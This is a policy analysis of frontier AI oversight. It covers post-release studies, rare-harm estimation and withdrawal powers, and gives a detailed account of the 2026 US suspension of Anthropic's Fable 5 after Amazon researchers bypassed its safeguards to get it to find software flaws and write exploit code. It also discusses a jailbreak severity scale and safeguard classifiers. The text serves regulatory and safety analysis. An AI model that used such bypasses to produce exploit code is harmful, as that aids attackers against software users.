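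Once a developer has made predictions for several models, a regulator can use that record to see whether the developer's pre-release tests tend to be too optimistic.

### Studies that take longer than the model lasts

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Cancer drugs that won conversion took a median of 3.1 years, or 37.2 months, to do so. If METR's trend continued for that long, task length would double about 10.3 times (37.2 / 3.6), and the newest models could complete tasks about 1,300 times as long as those the model under study could.

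| Time from the start of a study to its result | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months, as in the hypothetical licence | 1.4 | 2.6 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.7 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 3.1 years | 10.3 | About 1,300 times |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last for three years, and it concerns software, so biology may progress at a different rate. But the problem does not depend on the exact figure. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was quick by medical standards. It took about eight months from its first participants in June 2025 to publication in February 2026, and developers had released better models by then.

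An out-of-date result can still be useful. If an old model gave novices substantial help, a more capable successor probably would too, unless its safeguards were better, so a regulator could tighten the rules for the new model straight away. If the old model gave no help, the successor still might. Unfortunately, this means that the reassuring results a developer needs to keep its permission go out of date much sooner than alarming ones.

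A standing uplift trial could save time by testing each new model within the same system, so that each one would not need its own trial. RECOVERY, the British COVID-19 trial, tested several treatments this way and added new ones as they appeared. The uplift trial would keep a laboratory, trained supervisors, approved tasks and a steady supply of new volunteers, and would assign some of the volunteers to each new model as soon as the developer had a finished version. Much of the work that delays a trial, such as ethical approval and task design, would already be done.

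If members of the comparison group can use ordinary search engines, they may get answers from AI, and those answers improve every few months. The difference between the groups could then shrink because the internet had become more dangerous rather than because the model was safe. This is another reason to compare each new model with a fixed older one, as the hypothetical licence does.

Even a standing trial could not shorten the time people need to learn, so if a laboratory task takes eight weeks, a study of it takes at least eight weeks. Recruiting participants during internal use or restricted release would let those weeks pass before the public gets the model. Makena also shows why it helps to start early, because its trial went badly once the drug was on general sale. Where developers replace models every few months, a confirmatory study that begins only after release will usually produce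 results about a model that few people still use.

### Harms too rare to wait for

Counting cases after release does not work for the worst dangers, however quickly it is done. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a model causing a catastrophe is below 1% a year, a regulator using the formula for driverless cars would need 3.0 / 0.01 = 300 years without a catastrophe. If one occurred during that time, the regulator would have allowed the harm the study was meant to prevent.

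A quiet year therefore provides very little reassurance. Take the earlier example in which a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and suppose that a dangerous model has a 5% chance of leading to a catastrophe each year. After a year in which nothing happens, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) = 9.5%

The estimate has hardly moved. A developer that points to its clean record with biological weapons is offering evidence of about this strength.

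Researchers can learn more by breaking the path to a catastrophe into steps that happen more often or that they can test safely. For biological attacks, the expected number of successes each year might be the number of serious attempts, times the share that get past the safeguards, times the share of those that succeed. If there were 50 attempts a year, 2% got past the safeguards and 5% of those succeeded, the expected number would be 50 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.05, or an average of one successful attack every 20 years. Monitoring and planted cases give some information about the number of attempts, attacks by hired testers about the share that get past the safeguards, and uplift trials about the share of those that succeed.

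If each of the three figures could be too low by a factor of three, the final estimate could be too low by a factor of 27. The steps may also be linked, because the people most able to defeat the safeguards are likely to be the most skilled in the laboratory. But the calculation shows which study would reduce the uncertainty most, so a regulator can require that study first. The estimate can also be updated before an attack happens. If testers find a new method that gets 20% of requests past the filters instead of 2%, the estimated risk rises tenfold.

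Near misses can also provide evidence. Companies that make DNA to order often screen orders, and a rise in suspicious orders from people not affiliated with a laboratory would be an early sign that novices were getting further than before. This would not identify the model responsible, but investigators could compare the rise with the dates on which developers released new models or loosened their safeguards, and with the records of any accounts they could link to the buyers. This would require the developer and the DNA companies to agree before release on what to record, how long to keep it and who could combine the two sets of records.

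## Withdrawing and restoring a released model

Monitoring after release is useful only if somebody can act on the findings. When a model runs on its developer's servers, withdrawing it is technically easy, because the developer can cut off every user within minutes. It is harder to decide who may order a withdrawal, what evidence they need, and how the model will be restored.

### What a withdrawal power needs

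A law that lets an authority withdraw a released model should contain five things:

- a trigger, which is the event that allows the authority to act, such as a confirmed way around a safeguard;
- a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be;
- notice, so that the developer learns what the authority has found and how long it has to respond;
- a way to contest the decision before someone who did not make it;
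- a route back, which tells the developer what it must fix or show before the model can return.

Regulators had a clear trigger for grounding the Boeing 787, two battery failures within nine days, and they let it fly again with a safer battery design. Too much protection for the company can also cause harm, as when the drug Makena stayed on sale for 30 months after the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing it.

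### Suspending on weaker evidence

An emergency suspension should need less evidence than permanent removal because a mistaken suspension does less harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hosted model provides 1 unit of benefit a day and has 200 days of useful life left. Someone reports a way around its safeguards. If the report is right, attackers will do 10 units of harm a day. A ten-day investigation will settle whether the report is right.

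Let p be the chance that the report is right. Suspending the model for those ten days gives up benefits worth 10 and prevents an expected harm of p × 100, so it is worthwhile if p is above 10%. Removing the model for good on the first day is worse than suspending it unless the danger is already certain. If p is 20%, for example, there is an 80% chance that a suspended model can return for its last 190 days, so permanent removal would give up an expected benefit of 152.

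The cut-off for suspension falls further if attackers hurry to use the flaw before someone fixes it. If they could do harm of 500 in the first ten days, suspension would be worthwhile at any p above 2%.

At such low standards, most suspensions will prove unnecessary. If the authority acts whenever p is 10%, nine in ten of the reports it acts on will be wrong, and each time customers will have lost the model for nothing. A suspension without an end date also removes the model permanently on weak evidence. An emergency order should therefore expire after a short, fixed time unless the authority meets a higher standard, and it should restrict only as much of the model as the danger requires.

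### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

Within the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

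The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. The order also has no procedure for withdrawing a released model. The government withdrew two models ten days after the order was issued, before the framework existed.

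### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company who said the government knew the release date and did not object.

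Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

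On 12 June, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

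The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

### What each side said about the evidence

The administration called the flaw grave but published no technical evidence when it acted. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

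Amazon declined to discuss the evidence in public, saying only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Two people familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had expressed concern to Bessent about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. An administration official, by contrast, told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same threat.

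Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws. After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers had got the model to identify several flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic considered this routine defensive work, which it had set its safeguards to block only as a precaution.

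Few outsiders saw the report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read a copy from Anthropic and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes other experts who thought that no real risk justified the action. It also quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and wants independent testing to replace companies' blog posts about their own tests.

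The closest thing to an independent finding came from CAISI, the government's evaluators, who tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce Secretary Lutnick's public comments were consistent with Anthropic's summary. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

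### Why the comparison with weaker models mattered

Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, and taking Fable 5 offline did not stop them from doing it.

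But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A bypass that works on easy problems might also work on hard ones that only a model as capable as Mythos can solve. To rule that out, testers would have to try the same bypass on flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't describe such a test. The comparison must also be fair, because a weaker model may find a flaw easily if testers point it to the right code but fail if it has to search a large program and discard false alarms.

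The two sides may therefore have been answering different questions. The government seems to have worried about what a bypass of such a capable model could lead to, while Anthropic measured what this bypass had produced. With a written standard, they would have known which question to settle first.

It would also have shown Anthropic what it had to do to get the models back. Herrera and Nolan describe press accounts in which officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible at present. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected. A developer can fix a reported flaw, but it cannot meet the first of these demands and has no control over the second.

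### The new safeguard and its cost to users

Anthropic restored Fable 5 with an additional classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. This figure is little indication of how well it would block other techniques, including variations that attackers might develop to get around it.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many. When nearly all requests are legitimate, even a small error rate blocks many of them. Suppose a model receives 10 million programming requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. It blocks 990 malicious requests and 99,990 legitimate ones, so about 99 in every 100 blocked requests are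 legitimate.

Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws that Fable 5 was reported to have found. The change therefore improved safety little for flaws that simple, while programmers were interrupted more often and got more answers from a weaker model. It may have helped more with harder flaws, if the bypass would have worked on those too.

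### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic blamed the dispute partly on the lack of any agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and Anthropic published an early version in July. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Evaluators score a jailbreak on four measures and add the scores:

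| Measure | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public or easy to find |

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which evaluators may raise, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon.

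The scale is a reasonable first attempt because it separates questions that the parties treated as one in June. The rule against lowering a score also makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. But Anthropic wrote the scale just after losing two products for 18 days over a jailbreak it considered minor. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score zero for capability gain, and the other three measures would not count. The scale would then have settled the dispute in Anthropic's favour, using evidence Anthropic had supplied. Its partners are not neutral either, since several develop or sell models. An independent body should at least choose the comparison models and do the scoring.

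The baseline for judging how serious a jailbreak is also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell then would have been serious. Now that every scanner detects the flaw, the same jailbreak would score zero, although the model did the same thing in both cases. That makes sense for a single flaw that people have had years to fix, but it is less reassuring for a general ability. As developers release models that can find harder flaws, the baseline rises, and each new jailbreak looks less serious even if hospitals and power companies are no better defended. Evaluators could report two scores, one measured against current tools and one against a fixed older model.

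The discoverability score can be zero if a trusted researcher keeps the technique confidential, so a developer gets a lower rating when outsiders cannot check its claims. But an attacker may find the technique independently at any time.

The draft also doesn't specify when a model should be taken offline. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it doesn't commit to suspending the model. A government would still need to decide which severity level justifies which response.

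### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It had never before used one to restrict every foreign national worldwide from accessing a product.

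The main legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's home country. This rule fits an employee who can copy a model's weights much better than a customer who sends questions and receives answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce had also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to all foreign nationals.

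The government can argue in reply that access may transfer part of the technology, because people abroad can use a model's answers to train a copy of some of its abilities. Rozenshtein suggests that answers useful for building cyber weapons might count as controlled technology, and considers the legal basis at least plausible. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis, calls the government's case persuasive on one reading, because officials who fear that a dangerous ability is spreading should stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. But Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

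No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, which relied on Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned. Its lawyer complains in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Officials from several parts of the government took part in the decision, but there was no formal interagency review of the evidence. The NSA had reportedly wanted emergency controls before Fable 5's release, partly because Anthropic had expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, objects that officials made the decision in private, without independent validation or a public written record.

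### Is this licensing in practice?

The administration maintains that its system is voluntary. Section 3(c) disclaims licensing, and officials describe the June order as a last resort against one company that would not fix an urgent problem. They lifted it once Anthropic had added a safeguard. Sacks also denied any connection with the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. If the government believed a public product could help attackers break into banks, it had good reason to act quickly, and even the Center for American Progress' highly critical *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

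It objects to the system as a whole. After the June order, a developer that received a "request" from the White House knew what might follow a refusal. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for clearance before releasing it widely. An official had already told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first. People who otherwise disagree about AI regulation have reached similar conclusions. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary preapproval regime.

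That description seems right for the few companies with models this capable. A developer that needs the government's agreement before a major release is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. But an ordinary licensing law would also specify what the developer must prove, set a deadline for the agency, and allow an appeal.

The framework that might have supplied those rules is still secret. The administration finished it by 1 August and showed it to selected companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out, and that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework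 covered. The government has a fair reason to keep the hacking benchmark classified, since publishing the questions would help developers train for the test and might help attackers, but that reason does not apply to the deadlines, the grounds for restricting a model or the appeal procedure.

### A narrower emergency power

Rasser proposes that Congress create an independent agency with CAISI as its technical base. After receiving a credible report of an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check it and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to get independent validation and publish a written decision within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, courts could review the result, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

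The remedy would be proportionate to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require a correction and closer monitoring, while a serious one might require limiting the model to vetted users until the developer had fixed it. In June, for example, an order could have required Fable 5 to send every security-related request to a weaker model for a few days, while people using it for other work continued as usual.

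The suspension lasted 18 days, less than Rasser would allow for a final decision, so slowness was not its main fault. But a three-day check would have compared the bypass with weaker models before most of the disruption occurred.

An agency may not be able to assess a frontier model in 72 hours, but Rasser argues that it would only need to check one specific claim against results it already had from testing before release. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024, so it would need far more people to do this reliably. The agency should also require anyone who reports a flaw to disclose their financial interests, because a company might exaggerate a flaw to get a rival's product taken off the market. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic and also develops its own models.

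### Models that nobody can recall

All of these procedures require the model to run on servers its developer controls. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from hundreds of millions of people less than five hours after receiving the letter, and later added a classifier for all of them at once. It could have done neither if it had published the weights. The classifiers run alongside the model on Anthropic's servers, so someone with their own copy could leave them out. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help with published models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

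A developer that intends to publish a model therefore needs much stronger evidence beforehand. With the numbers in the earlier example, hosting a model that the developer can switch off is worthwhile if the chance of danger is below 50%, but publishing it is worthwhile only if that chance is below 5%. If the chance is 30% before testing, the developer can host the model without further evidence. To publish it, the developer would need a test that safe models pass about eight times as often as dangerous ones. Few existing tests of frontier models could support such a claim.

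Evaluators should test a published model without safeguards and after retraining it for dangerous tasks, because tests of filters and account checks are irrelevant to it. They should also leave a margin for the better software that others will build around it over the following years, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo.

A developer can gather some of this evidence by hosting the model for several months before publishing it, so that outsiders can look for dangerous abilities while the developer can still withdraw it. If comparable models become public in the meantime, publishing this one adds less risk. But a developer shouldn't rely on that alone, since each published model makes the next one look more acceptable.

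A law that requires such evidence would face the constitutional objections to licensing speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. One such protection would be a prompt court decision, which the Supreme Court required for film censorship. For published weights, the court would have to hear the case before release, because the government could not withdraw the weights afterwards even if it won.
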